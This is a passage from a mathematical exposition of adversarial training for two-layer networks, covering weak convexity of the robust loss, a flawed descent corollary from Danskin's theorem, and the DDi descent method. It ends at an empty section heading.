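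That lower bound comes from a worst case, and the matching upper bound, of order $M\eta\sqrt T+M\eta T/n$, does not depend on the radius. It is as large for an attacker who can barely change the input as for a powerful one. For convex losses, Xiao and colleagues use approximate smoothness to replace the first term with $\nu\eta T$, which vanishes as the radius goes to zero and leaves the bound for ordinary training. But this term grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $\sqrt T$, so their bound is smaller only while $T$ is below about $(M/\nu)^2$. If the largest jump is a hundredth of the largest gradient, that is 10,000 steps.

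Xiao and colleagues suggest that the term $\nu\eta T$ may explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images is still rising. In their experiments with a fixed step size, test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as expected from this term. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) also obtains bounds that grow with the radius and cover ordinary training when the radius is zero. For the two-layer network, Zhang and colleagues recover the $\eta\sqrt T$ term without assuming convexity, provided the attack is exact and the width is at least $H^2C^4\eta^2(T+1)^2$.

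## Is it convex? Measuring how far it falls short

Kinks would matter less if the robust loss were convex, because subgradient steps get close to the minimum of a convex loss even when the loss has kinks. The robust loss of a two-layer network is not convex in the hidden weights, but for a smooth activation we can bound how far it is from convex, and the bound shrinks as the network widens.

### A hidden unit that bends the loss downwards

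A midpoint comparison has already shown that the ordinary loss of a two-unit network is not convex. The second derivative, which is never negative for a convex function, also measures how sharply the loss bends downwards. Take a two-unit softplus network with the single example $x=1$, label $+1$, and output weight $1/\sqrt2$ on the first unit. Give the second unit a large negative hidden weight, so that its output is practically zero. The ordinary loss then depends only on the first hidden weight $w$, and its second derivative is

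$$\tfrac12\,\ell''(f)\,\varphi'(w)^2+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,\ell'(f)\,\varphi''(w).$$

At $w=0$, the score $f$ is 0.490, and softplus has slope $1/2$ and second derivative $1/4$. The first term is 0.029 and the second is $-0.067$, so the curvature is about $-0.038$.

The negative term arises because softplus curves upwards and the loss falls as the score rises, so an upward curve in the score becomes a downward curve in the loss. This happens only in units whose output weight has the same sign as the label. The robust loss in the last section's kinked example was convex because both output weights were negative and the label was positive.

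### Swapping two units

A symmetry argument also proves non-convexity, without using derivatives. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) explains that reordering the neurons within a layer does not change the function a network computes. Here the output weights are fixed, so only units with equal output weights can be swapped, but any network with three or more units has such a pair.

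A swap produces a second weight setting with the same loss. If the loss were convex, it could not be higher halfway between the two settings than at either one. Suppose both output weights are $1/\sqrt2$ and the example is again $x=1$ with label $+1$. The loss is 0.106 at both $(3,-3)$ and $(-3,3)$ for the hidden weights, but 0.319 at their midpoint, $(0,0)$.

Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the straight path between two permuted copies of a large trained network also tends to cross a region of high loss. They report a recent argument that such symmetries are the only source of non-convexity, meaning that suitably permuted trained networks have essentially no barrier between them. This may describe trained networks well, but it cannot replace convexity in a proof. The curvature of $-0.038$ came from one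 active unit, so permutation symmetry did not cause it.

Symmetry can also keep gradient descent from reaching a minimum. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with the function $\ln\big(1+\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-3)^2+\tfrac12(w_1w_2-2)^2\big)$, which has minima at $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. On the line $w_1=w_2$, the gradient points along the line, so a run that starts there and takes small steps stays on the line. It ends at a saddle point near $(1.44,1.44)$, where the loss is lower on both sides of the line.

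### What an attacker changes

The robust loss has the same symmetry, because swapping units leaves the network's output unchanged at every input and so leaves the worst inputs unchanged too. In the swapping example, an attacker with radius 0.5 chooses $\tilde x=0.5$, which raises the loss at $(3,-3)$ and $(-3,3)$ to 0.231. The midpoint loss is still 0.319, because at zero weights the output doesn't depend on the input.

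The robust loss still cannot be convex at radius 1, although comparing the three losses no longer shows this, because the attacker can set the input to zero and make all three equal 0.319. Both output weights are positive and so is softplus, so the score is positive for every input and the robust loss stays below $\ln2$ for all weights. A convex function that is bounded above on the whole space must be constant, because any upward slope would eventually carry it past the bound. The robust loss is not constant, since it is 0.319 at $(0,0)$ and almost 0.693 at $(-10,-10)$. The same argument works for any attacker who is allowed to leave the input unchanged.

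In the one-unit example, the robust loss has a kink at $w=0$ and is non-convex near it. With radius 0.1, the worst input is 0.9 when $w$ is positive and 1.1 when it is negative, so the slope jumps from $-0.148$ to $-0.121$ as $w$ increases through 0. A convex function can have an upward jump in slope like this one, but the curvature is $-0.046$ just to the left of 0 and $-0.031$ just to the right, so the loss bends downwards on both sides.

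### The weak convexity lemma

A function $F$ is $\rho$-weakly convex if $F(W)+\frac\rho2\|W\|^2$ is convex. The constant $\rho$ measures how much upward curvature one must add to cancel every downward bend. It is 0 for $|w|$, which is already convex, and 1 for $\sin w$. No constant works for $-|w|$, because a parabola has no corner with which to cancel the downward one. (Some papers leave out the factor $\frac12$, so their constants are half as large.)

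Zhang and colleagues prove the following for the two-layer network with a perfect attack.

**Lemma.** The robust loss $F_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is weakly convex with constant $\rho=HC^2/\sqrt m$. In other words,

$$F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)+\frac{HC^2}{2\sqrt m}\,\|W\|^2\quad\text{is convex.}$$

*Proof.* Take one example with robust loss $r$, and any two weight settings $W$ and $V$. Let $\tilde x$ be a worst input at $W$.

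1. *Keep the old input.* At $V$ the attacker may still choose $\tilde x$, even if a worse input is available there. So
$$r(V)\ \ge\ \ell\big(yf(\tilde x;V)\big).$$

2. *Use the convexity of the logistic loss.* The graph of $\ell$ lies above its tangent line at the old score $z=yf(\tilde x;W)$. Since $\ell(z)=r(W)$,
$$\ell\big(yf(\tilde x;V)\big)\ \ge\ r(W)+\ell'(z)\,y\,\big(f(\tilde x;V)-f(\tilde x;W)\big).$$

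3. *Expand each hidden unit.* Because $\varphi$ is $H$-smooth,
$$\varphi(\langle v_s,\tilde x\rangle)-\varphi(\langle w_s,\tilde x\rangle)=\varphi'(\langle w_s,\tilde x\rangle)\,\langle v_s-w_s,\tilde x\rangle+e_s,\qquad |e_s|\le\tfrac H2\langle v_s-w_s,\tilde x\rangle^2 .$$
Multiplied by $\ell'(z)\,y\,a_s$ and summed over the units, the linear parts give exactly $\langle G,V-W\rangle$, where $G$ is the gradient of the loss at $W$ with $\tilde x$ held fixed.

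4. *Bound the errors.* The slope $\ell'$ is at most 1 in size, each $|a_s|$ is $1/\sqrt m$, and $\tilde x$ has length at most $C$. So the errors contribute at most
$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac H2\sum_{s=1}^m\langle v_s-w_s,\tilde x\rangle^2\ \le\ \frac{HC^2}{2\sqrt m}\,\|V-W\|^2 .$$

Together these give

$$r(V)\ \ge\ r(W)+\langle G,V-W\rangle-\frac\rho2\,\|V-W\|^2 .$$

5. *Turn the inequality into convexity.* Let $q(W)=r(W)+\frac\rho2\|W\|^2$. Since $\|V\|^2=\|W\|^2+2\langle W,V-W\rangle+\|V-W\|^2$, the quadratic terms cancel and
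$$q(V)\ \ge\ q(W)+\langle G+\rho W,\,V-W\rangle .$$
So at every point there is a plane that touches the graph of $q$ and never rises above it. Take the plane at $Z=tU+(1-t)V$ and apply the inequality to $U$ and to $V$. Adding $t$ times one result to $1-t$ times the other cancels the linear terms and leaves $tq(U)+(1-t)q(V)\ge q(Z)$, which is convexity. Averaging over the examples preserves it. ∎

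Only step 1 involves the attacker. The proof requires input lengths to be at most $C$, but otherwise assumes nothing about the data, the perturbation radius or the shape of the perturbation set. The argument still holds if the worst input at $W$ is far from the worst input at $V$.

If the attack is imperfect, the loss at the returned input may be up to $\beta$ below $r(W)$, which lowers the right side of the combined inequality by a further $\beta$. This $\beta$ does not shrink as $V$ approaches $W$, so the inequality no longer implies convexity in step 5. A convergence proof can still use the inequality, with $\beta$ as an error term.

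### How tight is the bound?

For softplus, two units and inputs of length at most 1, the lemma's lower bound on the curvature is $-0.25/\sqrt2\approx-0.177$. The curvature computed above was $-0.038$. The bound is lower because the proof drops the positive term, which is 0.029 here, and replaces the size of the logistic loss's slope, 0.38 at that point, with its maximum of 1.

However, no smaller constant would work for every set of weights. If the second unit is switched back on, with output weight $-1/\sqrt2$ and hidden weight 10, and the first hidden weight stays at 0, the score drops to $-6.6$. The slope of the logistic loss is then close to $-1$, and the curvature in the first hidden weight is $-0.176$.

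The network in that example has a high loss of 6.6. Near good weights, the loss bends downwards less. Zhang and colleagues prove that the slope of the logistic loss is never larger in magnitude than the loss. Using this in step 4 multiplies the quadratic correction by $r(W)$, which becomes $F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)$ after averaging over examples. At weights with a robust loss of 0.01, the correction is therefore at most a hundredth of the lemma's bound.

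General theory also gives a weak convexity constant, but a worse one. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) states that if a function is $L$-smooth jointly in both arguments, its maximum over one of them is $L$-weakly convex in the other. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) proves a version of this by adding $\frac L2\|W\|^2$ to each function before taking the maximum. Each sum is convex, so their maximum is also convex.

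With the two-sided Hessian bound for this network, that argument gives a constant of $C^2(\frac14+H/\sqrt m)$, which never falls below $C^2/4$. The $C^2/4$ term comes from the curvature of the logistic loss, which is never negative and so can't make the robust loss less convex. Step 2 of the proof drops this term, leaving $C^2H/\sqrt m$, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

### A maximum keeps the lower bound and loses the upper one

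For any fixed perturbed input, the curvature of the loss is at least $-HC^2/\sqrt m$ and at most $C^2(\frac14+H/\sqrt m)$. By the lemma, the lower bound still holds after taking the maximum over inputs, but the upper bound does not.

Unfortunately, the descent lemma needs the ceiling. Tholeti and Kalvani (2019), in *Concavifiability and convergence*, point out that its proof uses only one consequence of smoothness,

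$$F(V)\le F(W)+\langle\nabla F(W),V-W\rangle+\frac L2\|V-W\|^2,$$

and show that a differentiable $F$ satisfies this for all $W$ and $V$ exactly when $\frac L2\|W\|^2-F(W)$ is convex. This is the mirror image of weak convexity, with the sign of $F$ reversed.

No finite $L$ satisfies the inequality in the last section's kinked example, because the slope jumps upwards at the kink. That robust loss is still convex, so its floor is zero, the best possible value.

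Whether the input is chosen to maximise or minimise the loss determines which bound still holds. Suppose a helper chose the allowed input with the lowest loss, instead of an attacker choosing the one with the highest. The resulting loss would also have kinks, but they would all bend downwards. If the input stays fixed as we move from $W$ to $V$, the loss stays below the quadratic upper bound for that input, and choosing a better input at $V$ can only lower the loss further. So a small enough gradient step would always reduce the helper's loss despite the kinks, unless the gradient was zero.

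*Lower- and upper-$C^2$ integrands* (Atenas, Jofré and colleagues, 2026) proves the general statement, including for losses that depend on random data. Locally, a function has a quadratic lower bound of this kind if and only if it is a maximum of twice-differentiable functions with bounded curvature. It satisfies the descent inequality if and only if it is a minimum of such functions. Every such maximum is weakly convex, however sharp its corners, so proving weak convexity does not rule out kinks.

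### What width does and does not help with

The floor rises towards zero as the network widens, but the kinks need not shrink. The kinked example can be widened to $m$ softplus units, all with output weight $-1/\sqrt m$. The attacker may still replace $x=0$ with anything in $[-1,1]$, and the two endpoints give equal loss wherever the hidden weights add up to zero. The same derivation gives a gradient jump there of length at least $\sigma(\sqrt m\,\ln2)$.

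| Width $m$ | Most downward curvature the lemma allows | Most upward curvature at a fixed input | Smallest gradient jump on the kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.427 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 | 1.000 |

In this example, widening the network makes the kink slightly sharper. If half the output weights are positive and half negative, the robust loss still has a kink at zero hidden weights, where every input gives a score of 0. The gradients there for $\tilde x=1$ and $\tilde x=-1$ differ by 0.5 at every width. A very wide network can therefore have a robust loss that is almost convex but still has large kinks.

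Zhang and colleagues describe the robust loss as behaving like a convex one once the network is as wide as their stability bound requires. In the lemma's notation, this requirement is $\rho\eta(T+1) \le 1$. For a fixed width and step size, it limits how long one can train.

Small curvature can also add up over a long distance. The robust loss at $V$ can fall below its linear prediction from $W$ by as much as $\frac\rho2\|V-W\|^2$. At width 10,000 and distance 5, this bound is 0.03, which is harmless. But if each of the 10,000 hidden weight vectors has to move by 1, the squared distance is 10,000 and the bound is 12.5, far too large to be useful. Width therefore helps only if the total distance from the starting weights to good weights, over all units, is small.

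### Where the idea came from

The lower bound on curvature was first useful in ordinary training, where Richards and Rabbat (2021), in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*, used it to bound the stability of gradient descent. If two runs take a gradient step on the same convex, smooth loss, a small enough step never moves them further apart. For a general non-convex loss, the standard bound multiplies the distance by up to $1+\eta L$ at each step. They showed that for a smooth, $\rho$-weakly convex loss, the factor is only $1/\sqrt{1-2\eta\rho}$.

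For softplus at width 10,000 with $C=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the distance can grow over a thousand steps by a factor of up to about 70 billion under the older bound, but by at most 1.28 under the newer one. These figures are for the ordinary loss. The older bound doesn't apply to the robust loss, which has no constant $L$.

Richards and Rabbat bound the negative curvature for losses with a bounded slope, including the logistic loss. In *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, Richards and Kuzborskij extend this to the squared loss. The lower bound on the curvature is still of order $-1/\sqrt m$, but its magnitude also grows with the distance between the two weight settings, because the slope of the squared loss is unbounded. The correction in their optimisation bound is therefore cubic in that distance, rather than quadratic as for the logistic loss. Zhang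 and colleagues add the attacker, which requires only step 1 of the proof.

### Limits of the lemma

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ comes from the size of the output weights, not from the width itself. For other fixed output weights, the same proof gives $\rho=HC^2\max_s|a_s|$. If the output weights are $\pm1$, adding units does not reduce $\rho$. If they have size $1/m$, $\rho$ falls faster, but the hidden weights must grow to produce the same scores. Richards and Rabbat study this trade-off for output scalings between $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/m$. In their experiments on three datasets, networks with smaller output scalings ended up with larger hidden weights.

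When the output weights are trained too, a single constant no longer bounds the downward curvature, because each hidden unit's downward curvature is proportional to its output weight, which now has no preset limit. Richards and Rabbat also find a term from the interaction between the two layers. Their bound on the curvature still shrinks with width if the output weights stay bounded during training, but that condition requires proof.

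The activation must also be smooth. For ReLU, $H$ is infinite, and both the proof and the conclusion fail. One ReLU unit with output weight $1/\sqrt m$, input 1 and label $+1$ is a counterexample when the other units contribute nothing. As its hidden weight passes zero from below, the slope of the ordinary loss drops from 0 to $-1/(2\sqrt m)$. This creates a downward corner, like that of $-|w|$, which adding a parabola cannot remove. An attacker with radius $\alpha<1$ multiplies the drop by $1-\alpha$, so the corner remains.

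Shumaylov, Budd and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Data-Driven Convex-Nonconvex Regularization*, prove that a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is weakly convex only if it is convex. For a fixed input, the score of a two-layer ReLU network is such a function of its hidden weights. Exact convex reformulations of ReLU training exist, but they replace the hidden weights with other variables.

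The lemma applies again if we approximate ReLU with a sharper softplus, $\varphi_k(u)=\ln(1+e^{ku})/k$ with large $k$. But this function's smoothness constant is $k/4$, so the width must grow in proportion to $k^2$ to keep $\rho$ fixed. At $k=100$, the network needs 10,000 times as many units as with ordinary softplus.

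## Does a gradient step lower the robust loss?

A gradient step does not always lower the robust loss. The weak convexity lemma limits how sharply the loss can bend downwards, but the descent lemma needs a limit on upward bends, and there is no such limit at a kink. No other argument can show that every step helps, because at some weights a gradient step raises the robust loss however small the step is. The two-unit network with a kink along a line has such weights. Mądry and colleagues published the opposite claim alongside their training method, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem. The corollary is false, but it became the usual justification for adversarial training.

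### The corollary and the slip in its proof

Take one training example with robust loss $r(W)$. Let $\bar x$ be a worst input at $W$ and let $h=\nabla_W g(W,\bar x)$ be the gradient of the loss with $\bar x$ held fixed. The corollary states that $-h$ is a descent direction for $r$ whenever $h$ is nonzero. Mądry and colleagues prove it by applying Danskin's formula to the direction $+h$. Since $\bar x$ is one of the inputs in the maximum,

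$$r'(W;h)=\max_{\tilde x\in B^*(W)}\langle\nabla_W g(W,\tilde x),h\rangle\ \ge\ \|h\|^2>0 .$$

From this they conclude that $-h$ lowers the loss.

The inequality is correct, but it describes a move up the gradient, and training moves down it. At a kink the loss can rise in both directions, so a rise in one does not imply a fall in the other. Danskin's formula for the direction that training actually takes is

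$$r'(W;-h)=\max_{\tilde x\in B^*(W)}\langle\nabla_W g(W,\tilde x),-h\rangle\ \ge\ -\|h\|^2 .$$

The input $\bar x$ contributes $-\|h\|^2$ to this maximum, so the slope along $-h$ is at least $-\|h\|^2$. It may be larger, since another tied input may contribute more. The slope is negative exactly when the gradient at every tied worst input has a positive inner product with $h$. If any of these inner products is negative, the loss rises.

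The corollary is true when there is a single worst input, because $r$ then has an ordinary gradient. It is also true for a helper who picks the input with the lowest loss, as *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) proves. In that case, Danskin's formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, so the slope is at most $-\|h\|^2$.

The uniqueness condition is easy to leave out when restating Danskin's theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) paraphrases the theorem as the claim that the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient at the worst input. It warns that real attacks do not solve the inner problem exactly, but it does not mention ties. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a more careful version for losses that are convex in the weights. This version yields only a subgradient, which does not necessarily give a descent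 direction.

Fabian Latorre and colleagues identified the error in 2023, in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. The simplest counterexample has one weight $w$ and an attacker who picks $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1:

$$\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]} w\delta=|w| .$$

Cevher, one of the paper's authors, works through this example in the lecture slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. At $w=0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, so the corollary implies that decreasing $w$ will lower the loss. But a step of size $\eta$ moves $w$ to $-\eta$ and raises the loss from 0 to $\eta$.

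In the two-unit network, a gradient step can raise the loss even at weights that are not a minimum. The example of $|w|$ does not show this, because $w=0$ is its minimum and no direction could lower the loss there.

### One step in the two-unit network

In that network, the worst input is always $+1$ or $-1$, and both give the same loss on the line $w_1+w_2=0$. At $w=(1,-1)$, for example, that loss is 1.425.

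Suppose the attack returns $+1$. The gradient there is $h=(0.393,\,0.144)$, with squared length 0.175, so a step with $\eta=0.1$ should lower the loss by about 0.0175. The step moves the weights to $(0.961,\,-1.014)$. The loss at the input $+1$ falls to 1.408, as predicted, but the loss at the input $-1$ rises to 1.437, which is now the robust loss.

No other step size would have worked. In this example the loss at each fixed input is convex in the weights, so the loss at $-1$ never falls below its tangent plane. Its gradient at the starting weights is $h'=(-0.144,\,-0.393)$, and therefore

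$$r(w-\eta h)\ \ge\ r(w)-\eta\langle h',h\rangle\ \approx\ r(w)+0.113\,\eta$$

for every $\eta>0$. By symmetry, the loss would also rise if the attack had returned $-1$.

However, a step from $(1,-1)$ along the negative of the average of the two tied gradients lowers the robust loss. That average is $(0.124,\,-0.124)$, and a step with $\eta=0.1$ leads to $(0.988,\,-0.988)$, where the robust loss is 1.422.

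Mądry and colleagues consider the case where projected gradient descent finds only a local maximum. They suggest applying the corollary to a smaller perturbation set on which that local maximum is the worst input. If we shrink the set in the example to $[0.5,1]$, the input $+1$ is the only worst one, and the step lowers the maximum loss on that set from 1.425 to 1.408. They add that the step reduces the loss at the adversarial example used, which is true for a small enough step. But the robust loss also takes into account inputs outside the smaller set, and in this example one of those inputs determines its value.

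### What happens over many steps

After the first step, $-1$ is the only worst input, and the next step moves the weights back almost exactly onto the line $w_1+w_2=0$. The table shows four steps with $\eta=0.1$, alongside a run that uses the average of the two tied gradients at each step.

| Step | Robust loss, one worst input | Robust loss, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4252 | 1.4252 |
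| 1 | 1.4366 | 1.4221 |
| 2 | 1.4193 | 1.4191 |
| 3 | 1.4304 | 1.4162 |
| 4 | 1.4137 | 1.4133 |

The run with a single worst input zigzags across the kink and raises the loss on every odd step shown. It still makes progress, because the gradients of two consecutive steps nearly cancel in the direction across the kink, so the two steps together roughly equal two averaged steps. At steps 2 and 4 it has almost caught up with the other run, but after three steps its robust loss is higher than at the start.

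A smaller step size makes the zigzag smaller but doesn't remove it. With $\eta=0.01$, the loss goes from 1.4252 up to 1.4263 and then down to 1.4246. After 40 such steps it is about 1.413, close to its value after 4 steps of the larger size.

With a constant step size, the zigzag does not shrink to zero. After several hundred steps at $\eta=0.1$, the weights alternate between about $(0.013,\,0.013)$ and $(-0.013,\,-0.013)$. The loss at both points is 1.306, which is 0.007 above the minimum, and further training does not reduce the loss. At $\eta=0.01$, the gap is about 0.0007.

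### How near a tie has to be

Exact ties between worst-case inputs are rare, and away from them a small enough gradient step lowers the robust loss. How small the step must be depends on the distance to the nearest kink. At $w=(1,-0.99)$, the input $+1$ is the only worst-case input and the robust loss is 1.4266. A step with $\eta=0.01$ lowers the loss to 1.4249, but a step with $\eta=0.1$ crosses the kink and raises it to 1.4327.

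More generally, suppose a rival input's loss is $\Delta$ below the maximum, and its gradient has inner product $-\kappa$ with $h$. A step of size $\eta$ raises the rival's loss by about $\kappa\eta$, so the robust loss increases once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $\Delta/\kappa$. As the weights approach the kink, $\Delta$ shrinks to zero, and so does the largest step that avoids raising the robust loss.

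Close rivals seem to be common in image networks. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima with tightly clustered losses that lay about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, at angles close to 90 degrees. Cevher shows similarly that the distances between optimised perturbations stay well above zero. Neither experiment measured $\kappa$, though, and rivals do no harm if their weight gradients agree.

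For the two-layer softplus network one can say when they disagree. The inner product of the weight gradients at two tied inputs $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x'$ of the same example is

$$\frac{\ell'(z)^2}{m}\sum_{s=1}^m\varphi'(\langle w_s,\tilde x\rangle)\,\varphi'(\langle w_s,\tilde x'\rangle)\ \langle\tilde x,\tilde x'\rangle ,$$

where $z$ is their common signed score. Everything in front of $\langle\tilde x,\tilde x'\rangle$ is positive, so the gradients conflict only if the two inputs themselves point more than 90 degrees apart. A Euclidean attacker can produce such a pair only with a radius above $\|x\|/\sqrt2$, about 71% of the length of the input. In the two-unit example the original input is 0, which makes the attacker unusually powerful. With a single training example and a small radius, the corollary's conclusion holds for this network after all.

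With two training examples, a gradient step can raise the robust loss even when the attack radius is small. A linear classifier is enough to show this. The inputs are $(0.12,\,1)$ and $(0.12,\,-1)$, both labelled $+1$, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. At $w=(1,0)$ the classifier labels every allowed version of both inputs correctly. Its output there doesn't depend on the second coordinate, so the attack may return $(0.02,\,1.1)$ and $(0.02,\,-0.9)$. The averaged gradient is then about $(-0.010,\,-0.050)$.

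A step along the negative of the average gradient raises the robust loss at a rate of 0.0024 per unit of step size, and since the loss is convex, it rises for every $\eta$. Increasing $w_1$ alone would lower the loss. The two large second coordinates nearly cancel in the average, and the remainder mostly reflects the attacker's arbitrary choice between tied inputs.

### Splitting the change in two

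For a general network, the change in robust loss over one step has two parts. Write $\tilde x_i^t$ for the adversarial example at step $t$. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, split the change as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_{t+1})-F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)=\ &\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(y_if(\tilde x_i^{t};W_{t+1})\big)-\ell\big(y_if(\tilde x_i^{t};W_t)\big)\Big]\\ +\ &\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(y_if(\tilde x_i^{t+1};W_{t+1})\big)-\ell\big(y_if(\tilde x_i^{t};W_{t+1})\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

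The top line is the change in loss on the old adversarial examples. These examples are fixed, so the descent lemma applies and the change is at most $-\eta(1-\eta L/2)\|G_t\|^2$, where $G_t$ is the averaged gradient and $L=C^2(\frac14+H/\sqrt m)$. The bottom line is the further change in loss from rerunning the attack on the updated weights, which is never negative if the attack is perfect. In the first step of the two-unit example, the loss on the old adversarial input fell by 0.017, but rerunning the attack added 0.029, so the robust loss rose.

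Wang and colleagues bound the attacker's gain by $\|W_{t+1}\|$ times the distance between the old and new adversarial examples. This holds because the network's output changes by at most $\|W\|$ per unit change in the input, and the slope of the logistic loss is at most 1 in absolute value. Both examples lie within $\alpha$ of the original input, so the gain is at most $2\alpha\|W_{t+1}\|$.

This bound need not be small, and it gets worse as training lowers the loss. Suppose inputs have length at most 1 and the positive and negative output weights balance, so that the network outputs 0 at the zero input. For the loss on an example to be 0.01, the signed score must be about 4.6, so the weights must have norm at least 4.6. With $\alpha=0.1$, the bound then allows the attacker to gain 0.92 in one step from weights where the loss is only 0.01.

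Wang and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, the robust training loss inevitably depends on the norm of the weights. One can avoid that dependence for a single step. Before the step, the loss at the new adversarial example was no higher than the loss at the old one. The step moves the weights by $\eta\|G_t\|$, which changes the loss at any fixed input by at most $C\eta\|G_t\|$. After the step, the attacker therefore gains at most $2C\eta\|G_t\|$ by switching from the old example to the new one, whatever the size of $W$.

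Even this bound is too weak to prove that the loss falls. The guaranteed drop is at most $\eta\|G_t\|^2$, and $\|G_t\|$ never exceeds $C$, so the attacker's possible gain is always at least twice as large as the drop. A smaller step does not help, because halving the step size halves both. In ordinary training, the error term in the descent lemma is proportional to $\eta^2$, so a small enough step makes it negligible compared with the drop, but the attacker's gain can be proportional to $\eta$. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a particular data distribution and bounding the average loss through the growth of the weights, instead of summing the changes from each step.

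### What "cannot guarantee" means

Zhang and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee a decreasing robust training loss without additional assumptions about the data. The guarantee they lack is roughly that there is a positive step size, depending only on the network and the bound on the inputs, below which every step lowers the robust loss, on any data set and from any weights with a nonzero gradient. For ordinary training, the descent lemma proves this with the limit $2/L$. The statement is false for adversarial training, because the two-unit network satisfies every condition of their setting and no step size lowers its robust loss from $(1,-1)$.

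If the robust loss has a nonzero gradient at $W$, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss. How small the step must be depends on $W$, and near a kink it may have to be arbitrarily small, so a step size fixed in advance isn't guaranteed to lower the loss.

Training can still lower the robust loss without a guarantee for each step. Mądry and colleagues report a steady decrease in the training loss on adversarial examples for both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). This trend is compatible with many individual steps that raise the loss, as in the table above. On CIFAR-10, their loss also drops sharply whenever they reduce the step size. Zigzagging across kinks would produce such drops, but so would the noise from training on random batches, and we cannot tell from the curves which was the cause.

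The result also concerns single gradient steps. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a more drastic procedure in which the trainer and the attacker take turns making the best response to each other's last move. They prove that this procedure may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique pure-strategy equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

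In the two-unit network, fully minimizing the loss against an old attack can leave the loss high at another input. Against the fixed input $+1$, the trainer does best by making both weights as negative as possible. At $(-10,-10)$, the loss at $+1$ is down to 0.693, but the loss at $-1$ is 14.1. A short gradient step limits how much the loss at $-1$ can rise before the next attack.

### A direction that does go down

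Latorre and colleagues propose to replace the usual update with one they call Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe the procedure for a batch of training examples:

1. Run the attack $M$ times from different starting points, which gives $M$ adversarial examples for each training example.
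2. Compute one gradient per run, averaged over the batch.
3. Among all weighted averages of these $M$ gradients, find the shortest one, $p$.
4. Rescale $p$ to length 1 and step in the opposite direction.

If the shortest average $p$ is nonzero, it has a positive inner product with every tied gradient, which is the condition for descent that the corollary omits. To see this, let $g$ be any of the tied gradients. Moving from $p$ a little way towards $g$ gives another weighted average, which cannot be shorter than $p$, so $\langle g,p\rangle\ge\|p\|^2$. If $p=0$, no direction lowers the loss to first order, as is the case at the minimum of $|w|$.

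A step against the equal average of the tied gradients can raise the robust loss. In the two-unit example, the equal average is also the shortest weighted average, but only because the tied gradients have equal length. If they were $(3,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, their equal average would be $(1,\,0.5)$, which has inner product $-0.5$ with $(-1,1)$, so a step against it would raise the loss. The shortest weighted average is about $(0.18,\,0.71)$. Its inner product with each gradient is about 0.53, so a small enough step against it would lower the loss.

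In practice the method is an approximation. An example may have infinitely many worst inputs, but the attack finds at most $M$. A batch of $K$ examples with $M$ adversarial examples each allows $M^K$ combinations, and the procedure uses only $M$ of them. The attack also returns inputs whose losses are similar rather than exactly equal. Each update takes about $M$ times as much computation as a standard one.

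On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable with DDi than with standard adversarial training. Robustness also rose faster, but only early in training and in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch). They acknowledge that standard adversarial training of ReLU networks with batch normalisation still performed better, and that current theory cannot explain why.

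Those networks fall outside the theory for two reasons. ReLU violates the differentiability condition in Danskin's theorem. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one example depend on the others in the batch, so the attacks no longer separate into one problem per example. In an ablation, Cevher also lists momentum among the elements the theory leaves out. Momentum averages recent gradients by adding a share of earlier steps to each new one, so it could cancel part of a zigzag without any special choice of direction. It is an open question whether this explains the good results of standard training.

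A later experiment gives another reason for caution about DDi. Raina and colleagues, who include Cevher, used it to train DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Under one attack that substitutes words, accuracy rose from 20% with ordinary training to 61% with DDi. But standard adversarial training reached 64% when it also rescaled every gradient to length 1, and ordinary training with the same rescaling reached 53% without any attacks during training.

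The rescaling had made the models almost 100% confident in every answer, which gave the attack little signal. When Raina and colleagues corrected the confidence, most of the apparent robustness disappeared. A fair test of the DDi direction therefore has to compare it with standard adversarial training that uses the same rescaling. These results are for text, so they do not show that the CIFAR-10 gains were illusory.

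## What can be proved without assumptions about the data

A gradient step that raises the robust loss can still bring the weights closer to a good network. In the two-unit example, the step from $(1,-1)$ raised the robust loss from 1.425 to 1.437 but cut the distance to the best weights, $(0,0)$, from 1.414 to 1.397. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence by tracking this distance instead of the loss. Their result holds for any training data and any perturbation set with bounded inputs. But it applies only to the best iterate, and it is useful only if a good network lies near the starting weights.

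### The distance argument

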